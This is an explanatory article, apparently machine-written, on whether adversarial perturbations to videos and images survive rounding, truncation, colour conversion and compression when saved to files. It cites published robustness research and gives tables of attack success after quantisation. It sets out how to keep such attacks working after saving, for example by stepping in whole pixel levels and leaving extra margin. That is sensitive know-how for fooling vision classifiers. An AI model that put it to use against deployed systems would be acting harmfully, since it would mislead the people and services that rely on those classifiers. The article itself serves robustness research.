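# Whether adversarial videos survive being saved to disk

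## What happens to an adversarial video between memory and a file?

An adversarial video is a clip that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. A viewer may notice nothing, but a classifier that labelled the original clip "playing guitar" returns a different label for the altered one. The idea comes from research on still images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly to make a classifier err. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered video and the original.

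Attack programs compute perturbations in floating-point numbers, which can take fractional values. An ordinary video file stores each colour value as a whole number, usually from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is a pixel level. Most video files are also compressed. Many perturbations measure only a few levels, so saving can introduce errors about as large as the perturbation. A clip that fools a model in memory may therefore fail to fool it after being saved and reopened.

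### How an attack computes a perturbation

A classifier turns pixel values into a score for each possible label. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the scores are. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. An attacker with white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture and weights, can compute this gradient exactly. An attacker without that access often computes the perturbation on a different model and hopes it also works on the target.

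The simplest use of the gradient takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

altered = original + ε × sign(gradient)

Their explanation of why such small changes suffice starts with a model that multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average magnitude *m*, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε × *m* × *n*. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Sixteen colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels already contain about 2.4 million values.

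Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step moves any colour value further from its original than the maximum perturbation, ε, PGD clips it back to that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test of a model's robustness.

A single gradient sign step produces whole pixel levels whenever ε is a whole number of levels. PGD, as Mądry and colleagues run it, starts from a random point within ε of the original, so most values include a fraction of a level from the start. Steps of whole levels don't remove that fraction, though clipping can, and the final change to a value can be almost anywhere between −ε and +ε.

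### From the attack program to the model

Take four neighbouring pixels in a flat patch of a frame, each with red 142, green 97 and blue 62. Suppose that PGD, with an ε of 2 levels, has raised red to 143.6 in two of them and lowered it to 140.4 in the other two. (A real attack would change green and blue too; leaving them alone keeps the arithmetic short.)

The program first has to convert these numbers to whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest integer gives 144 and 140, so a change of 1.6 levels becomes 2. A change of 0.4 would have vanished. Some programs instead cut off the decimals, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, list alongside rounding as a standard method. That would give 143 and 140 here, which are unequal changes of +1 and −2. If the program then saves each frame as a PNG image, whose compression is lossless, reading the file returns the same whole numbers.

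Before compressing most video, software converts red, green and blue into one brightness value (luma) and two colour-difference values (chroma). One common standard computes luma as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. An unaltered pixel in the patch has a luma just below 106.5, which rounds to 106. The pixels the attack raised have a luma of 107.1, which rounds to 107. The pixels it lowered have a luma of 105.9, which rounds to 106, the same value as an unaltered pixel.

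Chroma loses more because most video files store it at half the resolution in each direction, so all four pixels share one pair of chroma values. Since red went up in two pixels and down by the same amount in the other two, the average stays the same and the shared pair matches that of the clean patch. After conversion back to red, green and blue, the lowered pixels are 141, 97 and 62, the same as clean pixels converted the same way, and the raised pixels are 142, 98 and 63. The alternating change in red has become a faint brightening of two pixels before compression begins. A lossless codec, a compression method that returns exactly the values it received, therefore does not guarantee a lossless file, because the conversion may already have discarded information.

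A lossy codec such as H.264 then discards fine detail to save space. It also builds many frames from others, so damage or distortion can spread through the clip. In *NetFlick* (2023), which attacks codecs built from neural networks, the encoder also uses earlier, already perturbed frames as references when it turns altered frames into a bitstream. The decoder then rebuilds the frames before a classifier reads them. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports that frames altered only by adding a perturbation may stop being adversarial after compression and decompression.

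After decoding, the loading software resizes each frame to the model's input size. Each new value is typically a weighted average of several old ones, which blurs patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. The software then normalises the frame by subtracting a constant from each value and usually dividing by another. This can be reversed with practically no loss, but an attack that works on normalised values has to reverse it before saving. Petrov and Hospedales (2019) did so for still images in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They reversed the normalisation, clipped the results to the range 0 to 255, clipped them again to the allowed perturbation, and rounded.

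### What a given epsilon means in pixel levels

Researchers usually state ε as a fraction of 255, because they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. An ε of 8/255 is 8 pixel levels. A 2017 contest at the machine-learning conference NIPS, described by Kurakin and colleagues, used limits of 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still follows the convention, giving accuracy at an ε of 4/255 as its example of a standard robustness claim.

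A perturbation limit is easy to misread when the model's inputs are normalised. Suppose a model's loader scales pixels to the range 0 to 1, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation of 0.225. An attack that clips its perturbation to 0.03 in the normalised space can change a pixel by at most 0.03 × 0.225 × 255, or about 1.7 levels. Someone who takes 0.03 as a fraction of the 0-to-1 range will expect 7.7 levels, more than four times as much. The table gives the conversion for several input scales. The second and fourth rows use the preprocessing that Petrov and Hospedales describe for two families of image classifiers, Inception and VGG.

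| Scale of the model's inputs | One pixel level equals | An ε of 0.03 allows | ε needed for 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 7.7 levels | 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 (Inception) | 0.0078 | 3.8 levels | 0.063 |
| 0 to 1, then divided by 0.225 | 0.0174 | 1.7 levels | 0.139 |
| 0 to 255, mean subtracted (VGG) | 1 | 0.03 levels | 8 |

The best-known picture in the field is easy to misread this way. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an early Inception model, gave to a photograph, using an ε of .007. On a 0-to-1 scale that would be 1.8 levels, but they explain in the caption that it corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion, which is one level.

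Clipping can go wrong in a normalised space too. VGG preprocessing subtracts a different mean from each colour, so the lowest and highest valid values differ between red, green and blue. Petrov and Hospedales had to clip again after converting back because the attack software they used accepted only one minimum and one maximum for all three colours.

### Why so many attacks never reached a file

Gradient methods treat pixel values as continuous, but a saved file stores them as whole numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described the usual workaround, which is to solve the continuous problem and round the result. They noted that earlier work had largely ignored the whole-number requirement. This mattered little for the attacks of the time, because a gradient sign attack with an ε of 0.1 moves each value by about 25 levels,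 and a rounding error of at most half a level rarely changes the outcome. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks made much smaller changes, so they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

That precaution remained unusual. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) reviewed 25 papers on adversarial attacks from major computer-vision conferences of 2019. In 88% of them, the attack produced a matrix of real numbers, which is not yet an image. Only three papers clearly used whole pixel values, and two of those had little choice because they studied physical attacks, with printed patches or patterns on a screen. The illustrations in the other papers must have been rounded before publication, so the published examples may no longer have fooled the models. Bonnet and colleagues also point out that research on defences measured accuracy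 on original images, which have whole pixel values, but robustness on attacked images that lacked them. A defence that only checked for whole pixel values would therefore have blocked most of the attacks.

They blame a mistaken view of the attacker, and as evidence they quote the report on the NIPS contest: "the adversary can choose specific float32 values as input for the model" (float32 is a common floating-point format). The quotation is weaker evidence in context, because it comes from a general list of scenarios where Kurakin and colleagues distinguish a digital attack, with direct access to the model's input, from a physical one that passes through a camera or microphone. In the contest itself, attack programs read PNG images and had to write their output as PNG too, and the limit on how much they could change each pixel value was at least 4 levels.

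In the white-box setting, Bonnet and colleagues write, attackers know everything about the target and can build a copy of it in their own garage. They can feed the copy any numbers they like, but they aim to fool the original, which runs somewhere else and accepts only files from them. For example, someone who knows the source code of a social network's image tagger still has to upload a picture in a format that the network accepts.

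Models do receive fractional numbers, because loaders rescale and resize their input, but Bonnet and colleagues argue that this doesn't help the attacker. Rescaling converts each whole value to a corresponding fraction, so the attacker has no new values to choose from. Resizing does create values in between, but it happens inside the classifier, after the attacker has submitted the file. Kurakin and colleagues had offered a different example, a PNG file built so that the receiving service reads it incorrectly. Bonnet and colleagues consider this an attack on the software that opens images, which is a different security problem. They add that an attacker who could inject arbitrary floating-point numbers would have no reason to stay between 0 and 1, a limit that the same literature assumes.

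For attackers outside the system this seems right, with small exceptions. Zhu and colleagues note that TIFF and OpenEXR files can hold floating-point pixels, but that these formats have only limited, specialised use in AI. An insider who can pass arrays straight to the model needs no file at all. The case is stronger for video, because upload platforms often transcode clips, meaning they decode them and compress them again with settings the uploader does not choose. The attacker then controls the file but not the numbers that reach the model, so a saved video falls somewhere between the digital and the physical attack on Kurakin and colleagues' list.

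Skipping the file is reasonable when nobody is modelling an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates research on a model's worst-case behaviour from research on stopping a real adversary, such as someone trying to get past a particular spam detector without access to the model, and argues that the purpose should decide the method. Mądry and colleagues define robustness in the worst-case sense. For each input, they ask how large the loss can become over *all* perturbations within ε, and they train the model to keep that maximum small. Every whole-number perturbation of up to 8 levels belongs to the continuous set with an ε of 8/255. A model that withstands the whole set therefore withstands anything an 8-bit lossless file could carry within the same limit, which makes testing in memory the more cautious test.

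The same holds for a certified model, which has a mathematical guarantee for every perturbation up to a given size. A single counterexample in memory breaks the guarantee, even if no file could store it. Severity rankings made in memory are harder to apply to saved files. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* describes an auditor with white-box access who searches for a model's weakest points and ranks failures as more severe when smaller perturbations cause them. A failure caused by a perturbation of half a pixel level therefore ranks as more severe than one at 4 levels, but an 8-bit file can't store the half-level perturbation, because two different 8-bit images differ by at least one level somewhere.

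The cautious reading doesn't extend to lossy video either, because a codec can move a pixel value further from the original than ε allows. The decoded clip may therefore lie outside the set that the test in memory covered.

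## When does rounding to whole pixel values erase a perturbation?

When a file is lossless and stores red, green and blue directly, as a PNG frame does, rounding is the only step that can damage the clip. Researchers have described that damage very differently. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes a slight loss of quality, while Bonnet and colleagues write that rounding almost always turns an adversarial sample into a harmless image. The two papers consider different attacks. Whether a perturbation survives depends on how many pixel levels the attack moves each value and on the margin, which is how far the model's score for the wrong label exceeds its score for the right one.

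### Rounding acts on the perturbation alone

Call an original colour value *x*, the change that the attack makes to it *u*, and rounding to the nearest whole number R. The original came from an 8-bit file, so *x* is already whole. Adding a whole number to *u* leaves its fractional part as it was, so rounding after the addition gives the same result as rounding before it:

R(*x* + *u*) = *x* + R(*u*)

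In the earlier example, raising a red value of 142 by 1.6 gives 144 whether the change is rounded before or after it is added. The original pixel value usually doesn't affect the result, so a change of 0.4 levels vanishes in dark and bright pixels alike. The ends of the scale cause little trouble, because an attack clips to 0 and 255, which are whole numbers. The original value does matter when the sum is an exact half, because many numerical programs round halves to the nearest even number, so 142.5 becomes 142 while 143.5 becomes 144.

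A sign perturbation moves every value up or down by the same ε, so after rounding, every value has moved by R(ε). If ε is below half a level, the saved clip is identical to the original. If ε is between half a level and one level, rounding increases every change to a full level, which almost doubles the perturbation when ε is just above half. Larger values of ε also round to the nearest whole number, so 1.4 becomes 1 and 1.6 becomes 2. When Bonnet and colleagues rounded gradient sign attacks on the image classifier ResNet-18, any ε between a half and one gave the same result as an ε of exactly 1, which fooled the network on almost every image.

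Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible classifier should give the same label to two images whose differences are too small for the storage format to record. If a sign perturbation is smaller than half a level, saving the altered clip produces the same file as saving the original, so any classifier will give both the same label.

Choosing an ε that is a whole number of pixel levels also ensures that rounding never pushes a change over the limit. A change of at most 8 levels, for example, never rounds to more than 8. With an ε of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 7.65 levels, any value that the attack has pushed to the limit rounds to 8, and the saved file exceeds the limit. The most common limits avoid this problem because they are whole numbers of levels. *Keep It Real (2025)*, which deals with attacks on compression-based defences, gives 4/255 as usual for ImageNet photographs and 8/255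 for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

Truncation follows a similar equation but affects increases and decreases in pixel values differently. Pixel values are never negative, so dropping the decimals always lowers a fractional value. Zhu and colleagues list a third method, which always rounds fractional values up.

| Change made by the attack | Nearest whole number | Decimals cut off | Always up |
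|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| +0.7 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −0.7 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| +1.4 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| −1.4 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Rounding to the nearest whole number erases a sign perturbation of 0.3 levels that raises half the values and lowers the other half. Truncation returns the raised values to their originals but moves the lowered ones down by a full level. This darkens the frame by half a level on average. Relative to that average shift, half the values are still higher and half lower in the original attack pattern, but now by 0.5 levels instead of 0.3. Truncating a perturbation of 0.7 levels produces exactly the same file, so it weakens that pattern from 0.7 levels to 0.5.

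According to *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019), attacks that convert their output to whole numbers typically truncate towards zero. Truncating the finished pixel value gives the results in the third column of the table. If the program instead truncates the perturbation before adding it to the frame, +0.7 and −0.7 both become 0, and every change smaller than a full level disappears.

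### When the changes differ in size

Most attacks leave a perturbation whose values vary, so rounding erases some changes and enlarges others. To predict the overall result, Bonnet and colleagues treat the perturbation as a random list of *n* changes, one for each colour value. They fix its length at ρ, meaning that the squared changes add up to ρ², and assume every direction is equally likely. Then they calculate the expected squared length after rounding.

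When the changes are large compared with one level, the calculation is short. The quantisation error, meaning the difference between a value and the nearest value that the file can store, is then equally likely to fall anywhere between −½ and +½, and it has no connection with the change itself. The average of its square over that range is 1/12. Products of error and change average to zero, which leaves

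expected squared length after rounding = ρ² + *n*/12

Rounding lengthens the perturbation by adding a typical error of √(1/12), or about 0.29 levels, to each value. Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula for pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, where 1/12 becomes 1/(12 × 255²).

The formula fails for small changes because the rounding error then depends on the change. For example, a change of 0.2 always rounds to 0, so its error is always −0.2. Bonnet and colleagues therefore computed the perturbation's expected length after rounding without the formula, for colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. Rounding shortened the perturbation whenever the mean squared change, ρ²/*n*, was below about 0.08, or a typical change of 0.28 levels.

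With this many values, the individual changes in the model follow a normal distribution very closely, so it is easy to calculate how many survive rounding. The table shows the results for several sizes. "Typical" means the root mean square, the square root of the average squared change. The last column gives the share of the perturbation's effect on the model's score that remains after rounding. It also assumes that the perturbation points along the gradient and that the score responds in proportion to small changes.

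| Typical change before rounding, in levels | Values that still differ from the original | Typical change after rounding, in levels | Effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | fewer than 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost none |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.11 | 18% |
| 0.29 | 8.5% | 0.29 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.57 | 99% |
| 1 | 62% | 1.04 | 100% |

If the perturbation is 0.1 levels in size, only one or two of the 2.4 million values in a clip of 16 small frames would still differ from the original after rounding. At 0.29 levels, rounding leaves the perturbation's length unchanged but removes more than a third of its effect. It rounds a few of the changes to a full level and the rest to zero, and part of what remains points in directions that don't help the attack. At half a level and above, almost all of the effect survives.

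Attacks designed to make the smallest possible change belong in the top rows. When Zhang and colleagues let their attack output fractional values, its perturbations on ImageNet had an average length of 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.08 levels per value if spread evenly over a 299-by-299 colour image.

The threshold of 0.08 assumes that the perturbation has a random direction, the original has whole-number values, clipping at 0 and 255 is rare, and the attack computes the perturbation without taking rounding into account. It is also an average, so individual images may differ. The random direction matters most because it determines how the change is spread over the frame. A mean squared change of 0.04 can mean 0.2 levels everywhere, which rounding erases completely, or 2 levels in one value out of a hundred, which rounding leaves unchanged. Rounding erases a sign perturbation at any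 ε below half a level, which corresponds to a mean squared change of up to 0.25, about three times the threshold.

### Cancellation and boundary failure

Rounding can make a saved attack fail in two ways, which call for different remedies. In cancellation, rounding removes much or all of the perturbation, so the saved clip is the same as the original or close to it. Only larger changes, or a better way of choosing whether to round each value up or down, can help. In boundary failure, the perturbation survives, but the attack stopped just past the point where the model's label changes, and the rounding error moves the clip back across it. Continuing the attack further past that point can help.

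Bonnet and colleagues attacked four photographs with a form of PGD that limits the total length of the perturbation, then saved the results as PNG files. Against an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, the rounded perturbations had a typical size of 0.23 to 0.33 levels, and the classifier gave all four files their original labels again. Against a version of the network trained on adversarial examples, the perturbations measured 7 to 12 levels and were plainly visible, but three of the four files still went back to their original labels.

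Rounding has a typical error of 0.29 levels, so it can't have erased a perturbation of 12 levels. The attack had stopped too close to the boundary. The experiment made this more likely because, for each image, Bonnet and colleagues tried many limits and recorded the smallest perturbation that worked. They picked these photographs as some of the worst cases of visible distortion, so we can't use three out of four as an estimate of how often boundary failure happens.

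Rounding can undo the result of any search for the smallest perturbation. Zhang and colleagues observed that iterative attacks often find examples right beside the border between two classes, and that rounding sometimes moves these back into the true class. Petrov and Hospedales concluded that measurements of minimal perturbations are of little use in some cases, because an attacker has to round the pixels, which may make the classifier correct again.

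An attack with a fixed ε is less likely to stop at the boundary. PGD in its usual form keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it often ends past the boundary by some margin. Attacks that minimise the perturbation can include a margin too. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for how far the wrong label must lead before the attack switches to shrinking the perturbation, though Bonnet and colleagues set it to zero in their benchmark.

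### How much margin does rounding noise require?

This rough calculation illustrates how close to the boundary a clip must be for rounding noise to push it across. It assumes that the margin changes in proportion to small pixel changes. Let *g* be the gradient of the margin, where each entry is the number of points the margin gains when one colour value rises by one level.

For a sign perturbation, the total gain follows the same rule as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues:

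gain = ε × (sum of the absolute values of *g*)

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove the corresponding formula for the loss. They distinguish adversarial noise from random noise by the fact that the contributions of the separate values add up instead of cancelling.

Rounding errors that have no connection with the gradient do cancel for the most part. Each has an average of zero and a variance of 1/12. Their combined effect on the margin therefore averages zero too, with a standard deviation of

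noise = ‖*g*‖ / √12

where ‖*g*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *g*.

A video with 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels and three colour channels has *n* = 2,408,448 values. If the entries of *g* are normally distributed around zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. The ratio of gain to noise is then 0.8 × √12 × √*n* × ε, or about 4,300 × ε.

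Suppose a sign perturbation of one level gains the attack 10 points. The rounding noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.0023 points. If the correct label led by 9 points on the clean clip, the attack ends with a margin of 1 point, more than 400 times that standard deviation. If the correct label led by 9.999 points, the margin is only 0.001 points, and rounding has about a one in three chance of undoing the attack. So when ε is 1 or more, independent rounding noise matters only if the margin is almost zero.

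In the same example, rounding weakens the attack much more when its errors cancel the perturbation. A sign perturbation of 0.28 levels gains 2.8 points, and rounding removes all of them because every error points against the attack. Each error is still no larger than the typical error of 0.29 in the independent case. Rounding 1.4 levels down to 1 likewise removes 4 of 14 points, so the attack fails on a clip where the right label led by 12. Even an average error of 0.01 levels against the attack would remove 0.1 points, which is more than 40 times the standard deviation of the independent noise.

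PGD with a random start produces rounding errors that are fairly close to independent. If its steps and ε are whole numbers of pixel levels, each rounding error depends only on the fractional part of the random start, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The exceptions are values clipped to the limit, which have no rounding error because they are already whole levels.

The ratio of 4,300 also assumes a gradient spread over the whole clip. If only 1% of the values affected the margin, the ratio would fall to about 430 × ε, and if only one value did, to 3.5 × ε. The ratio grows with the square root of *n*, so one frame at the same resolution has a quarter of the ratio of the 16-frame clip. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the vulnerability of networks at the start of training grows at the same rate. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected it to grow in proportion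 to *n*, but they hadn't accounted for the smaller weights that layers with more inputs typically have.

Research on random noise supports the calculation. *Robustness of classifiers (2016)* proves for linear classifiers that random noise must be about √*n* times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended this to uniform noise, which is the usual model of rounding error, and to networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image. From it they derived how coarsely one can round an image before its label is likely to change, with a constant fitted to experiments:

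tolerable spacing ≈ 0.81 × √*n* × *r*

Here *r* is the smallest ε at which an attack could change the label, and "likely" means a probability of 1.5%. The prediction was a good match for the behaviour of the VGG-19 classifier on 8,000 ImageNet photographs. Most of the photographs could be reduced heavily, for instance to 3 bits, without changing their label.

The formula applies to a saved attack if the adversarial clip is the starting point and *r* is the size of the smallest sign perturbation that would restore the right label. Whole-number rounding has a spacing of 1 level, so with the example's 2.4 million values, rounding poses a risk to the attack only if *r* is below about 0.0008 levels.

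The result may not carry over to adversarial clips. Franceschi and colleagues tested ordinary photographs, and the margin may be less flat around an adversarial clip. Their images were also dithered, which adds noise so that the rounding errors are unrelated to the picture, and this favours the assumption of independence. Bonnet and colleagues found that a straight-line approximation of the loss was often poor for ResNet-18 and the ordinary ResNet-50, though much better for the ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. They used the gradient to choose which way to round each value, so their finding is weak evidence about random errors, which move the clip in no particular direction. But if the margin curves strongly, random errors no longer average out completely, and a clip would need more margin than the calculation suggests.

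### Attacks that stay on whole numbers

An attack can avoid rounding error by producing only whole pixel values. The basic iterative method, which resembles PGD without the random start, does this when ε is a whole number. It was introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which defines pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The method changes each value by one level per step, or 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. For an ε of 8, the paper's rule gives 10 steps.

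The attack starts from frames with whole pixel values. A sign step adds 1, subtracts 1 or, where the gradient is exactly zero, changes nothing, so the result is also whole. Clipping can only replace a value with 0, 255, the original plus ε or the original minus ε, all of which are whole. The same is true of each later step. The model therefore receives exactly the values that the file will store, so an attack that succeeds in memory also succeeds on the saved frames, however small its margin.

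*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem (2019)* defines "discretization error" as the largest error that arises from converting a real-valued adversarial image to whole numbers. That error is zero for the basic iterative method with these settings. In practice, though, computers store fractions such as 8/255 only approximately, so a value meant to be 150 may come back as 149.99999 when the computation uses the 0-to-1 scale. Rounding to the nearest whole number restores 150, but truncation gives 149, which is one level too low.

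Several common choices do introduce fractions:

- **Fractional steps.** A step of 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale, which Zhang and colleagues used for their iterative sign attack, equals 20.4 levels. Normalisation can hide the fault: with the divisor of 0.225 from the earlier example, a step of 1/255 moves a pixel by only 0.225 levels, and two such steps in the same direction still round to nothing. Attacks that scale the gradient to a fixed length, instead of taking its sign, give nearly every value a different fraction.
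- **Random starts.** In the CleverHans software library, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library (2016)* explains, PGD restarts from many such points. Rounding each starting point before the first step solves the problem, provided that the steps and ε are whole.
- **A fractional ε.** Even if every step is whole, clipping to 7.65 levels leaves a fraction in each value that reaches the limit.

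Rounding after every step can still erase small steps. If a step moves every value by less than half a level, rounding returns the frame to where it was. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack then wastes an iteration. With a fixed step of 0.4 levels, the attack would waste every iteration, because each one would start from the same frame.

Resizing can break a different step of the derivation, because it can produce fractional pixel values. Some loaders round these values after resizing, so the derivation still holds. Others keep the fractions, so an attack on the resized frames starts from values such as 142.4. Adding 0.3 to that value gives 142.7, which rounds to 143, while the original 142.4 rounds to 142. Adding 0.3 to 142.1 gives 142.4, which still rounds to 142. If the fractional parts are spread evenly, a change of 0.3 levels becomes a full level in 30% of the values and disappears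 in the other 70%, so its average size after rounding is still 0.3 levels.

The fractions left by resizing therefore act as dithering. They keep the rounding error from depending on the perturbation, so the estimate for independent noise applies even though ε is below half a level. For the 16-frame clip, a sign perturbation of 0.3 levels would gain about 1,300 times the standard deviation of the noise. Rounding would completely erase the same perturbation if the attacker had added it to frames with whole-number pixel values. The dithering helps only an attacker who saves the resized frames as a new clip at the size the model expects.

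## How much is lost when frames are saved without compression, and can better rounding restore it?

Researchers have measured this loss on still images that they rounded to whole pixel values or saved as PNG files. Video frames stored losslessly as red, green and blue values go through the same steps. In some experiments every attack survived, and in others nine out of ten failed. The arithmetic of rounding explains much of this spread. The attacks that failed most often made the smallest changes and stopped closest to the boundary between two labels.

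### Which attacks fail after saving

In 2019, *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* tested 20 published attack tools, counting successes in memory and again after converting the images to whole-number pixel values. Fourteen lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. The table shows seven tools that attacked the same 100 ImageNet photographs.

| Attack | How it finds the perturbation | Success in memory | Success after rounding |
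|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Whole-level steps along the sign of the gradient | 100% | 100% |
| GenAttack | Genetic algorithm, without gradients | 100% | 91% |
| L-BFGS | General-purpose optimiser that keeps the change small | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | PGD with gradients estimated from the model's answers | 100% | 53% |
| Decision-based attack | Starts at another image and moves towards the original | 100% | 28% |
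| DeepFool | Repeated steps to the estimated nearest boundary | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Optimiser that trades the size of the change against the label | 100% | 10% |

The tools attacked different networks with different settings, so the table isn't a fair ranking. Software settings also affect how many successes are lost. Foolbox, a library of attacks, by default follows an attack with a binary search between the original and altered images for the point where the label changes. Rounding undid 90% of the basic iterative method's successes with this search on, and none with it off. The search mixes the two images, which brings back fractional pixel values, and it leaves the result barely past the point where the label changes.

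The 10% for Carlini and Wagner's attack also depends on the settings. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on the same network, Inception-v3, and it still succeeded on every image after rounding. One reason is the size of the change. The error reported in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* corresponds to a typical change of about 0.31 levels. If that was the size before rounding, then under the normal-distribution model, rounding leaves about 70% of the effect, which is too little for an attack that stopped at the boundary. Zhang and colleagues allowed the attack only 100 gradient computations, and its typical change was about 0.67 levels. Rounding removes almost none of the effect of a change that size.

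The attacks also had different goals. Zhang and colleagues used an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, while the 10% refers to a targeted attack, which has to produce one particular label. A targeted attack fails if rounding moves the image to any other label, even a wrong one. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* measured both kinds with a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that limits the largest change to any value. After rounding, 68% of the untargeted attacks still worked, but only 24% of the targeted ones did.

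Bonnet and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs from the 2017 NIPS contest to attack ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. These networks labelled 84%, 93% and 69% of the clean photographs correctly, respectively. For each photograph, they recorded the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. Their success curves show, for every size *d*, the share of photographs for which a typical change below *d* was enough to fool the network.

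The four attacks compared on ResNet-18 fooled the network with changes of less than one level while the images stayed in memory. Rounding made them much less effective. As the arithmetic predicts, the gradient sign attack then fooled almost no photographs until *d* reached a full level. These results show the attacks at their most fragile, because they include only the smallest change that works. Size alone didn't decide which of the four PNG files that Bonnet and colleagues made for the adversarially trained network still worked. The three that failed had typical changes of 7.16, 9.84 and 12.06 levels, while the one that worked had 9.09.

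### Rounding, truncating and rounding up

The way a program converts fractional pixel values to integers can matter more than the choice of network. Zhu and colleagues took 1,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, attacked three networks with seven methods, and compared the three standard conversions. The table shows the share of adversarial ImageNet images that the network still misclassified after conversion.

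| Attack and network | Nearest whole number | Decimals cut off | Always up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, Inception-v3 | 24.6% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner, VGG16 | 33.7% | 75.3% | 74.1% |
| Six other attacks, all three networks | 85.1–98.8% | 87.6–99.0% | 86.5–98.9% |

Rounding to the nearest whole number is the most accurate of the three methods, but it did by far the most damage to Carlini and Wagner's attack. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which nearest rounding erases very small changes while truncation keeps part of the attack's pattern.

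The other six attacks lost a similar share under all three conversions. Zhu and colleagues set their maximum perturbation to 0.3, which would be about 76 levels on the 0-to-1 scale, so erasure is an unlikely cause. Boundary failure is more plausible. It could happen, for example, if the attacks stopped as soon as the label changed.

In *Versatile Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Image Recognition*, Zhang, Yao and Sakurai (2024) noticed, without giving figures, that classifiers became significantly more accurate on attacked images once the images had been saved as PNG files and reloaded. They suggested that the attacks might be unstable, or that saving or normalisation might lose information, but they didn't test these explanations. Their ε was 0.01. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this is 2.55 levels, which rounds up to 3, so rounding would have strengthened a gradient sign attack.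 If they ran from −1 to 1, as they often do for Inception models, it is about 1.3 levels, and rounding to 1 would remove about a fifth of the perturbation.

To keep the effect out of their results, they tested every defence on tensors, the arrays that the program holds in memory, rather than on frames saved as PNG files. They acknowledged that this might be one reason earlier defences did worse in their comparison than in the original papers.

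All of these experiments used image classifiers that predate 2025, such as Inception-v3, ResNet and VGG. Rounding changes an image in the same way whichever model processes it, so the arithmetic also applies to current vision-language models. The success rates don't carry over, because they depend on the margin an attack achieves on a particular model.

### Paying with a larger perturbation

An attack can also keep its success rate by making larger changes. Zhang and colleagues ran the same attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with and without requiring whole pixel values in the result. Each attack had 100 gradient computations per run. They report the length of the perturbation on the 0-to-1 scale. The table converts that length to a typical change in levels by spreading it evenly over the values of a 299-by-299 colour image.

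| Attack | Success, fractions allowed | Success, whole values | Typical change, fractions allowed | Typical change, whole values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | 100% | 100% | 2.20 | 2.41 |
| PGD with a limit on total length | 95% | 100% | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Decoupling direction and norm (DDN) | 100% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Boundary projection | 100% | 100% | 0.08 | 0.14 |

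The attacks' success rate barely fell, partly because of how Zhang and colleagues counted successes. For attacks with a fixed limit on perturbation size, such as PGD, they tried several limits on each image and kept the smallest that worked. If rounding ruined a small perturbation, a larger one could take its place. When they capped the perturbation's length at 1, or about half a level per value, PGD fooled the network on 61% of images with fractional values allowed and on none with whole numbers only. With only 20 steps, the success rate of DDN, an attack that adjusts the length of its perturbation after each step depending on whether it has succeeded, fell from 95% to 5%.

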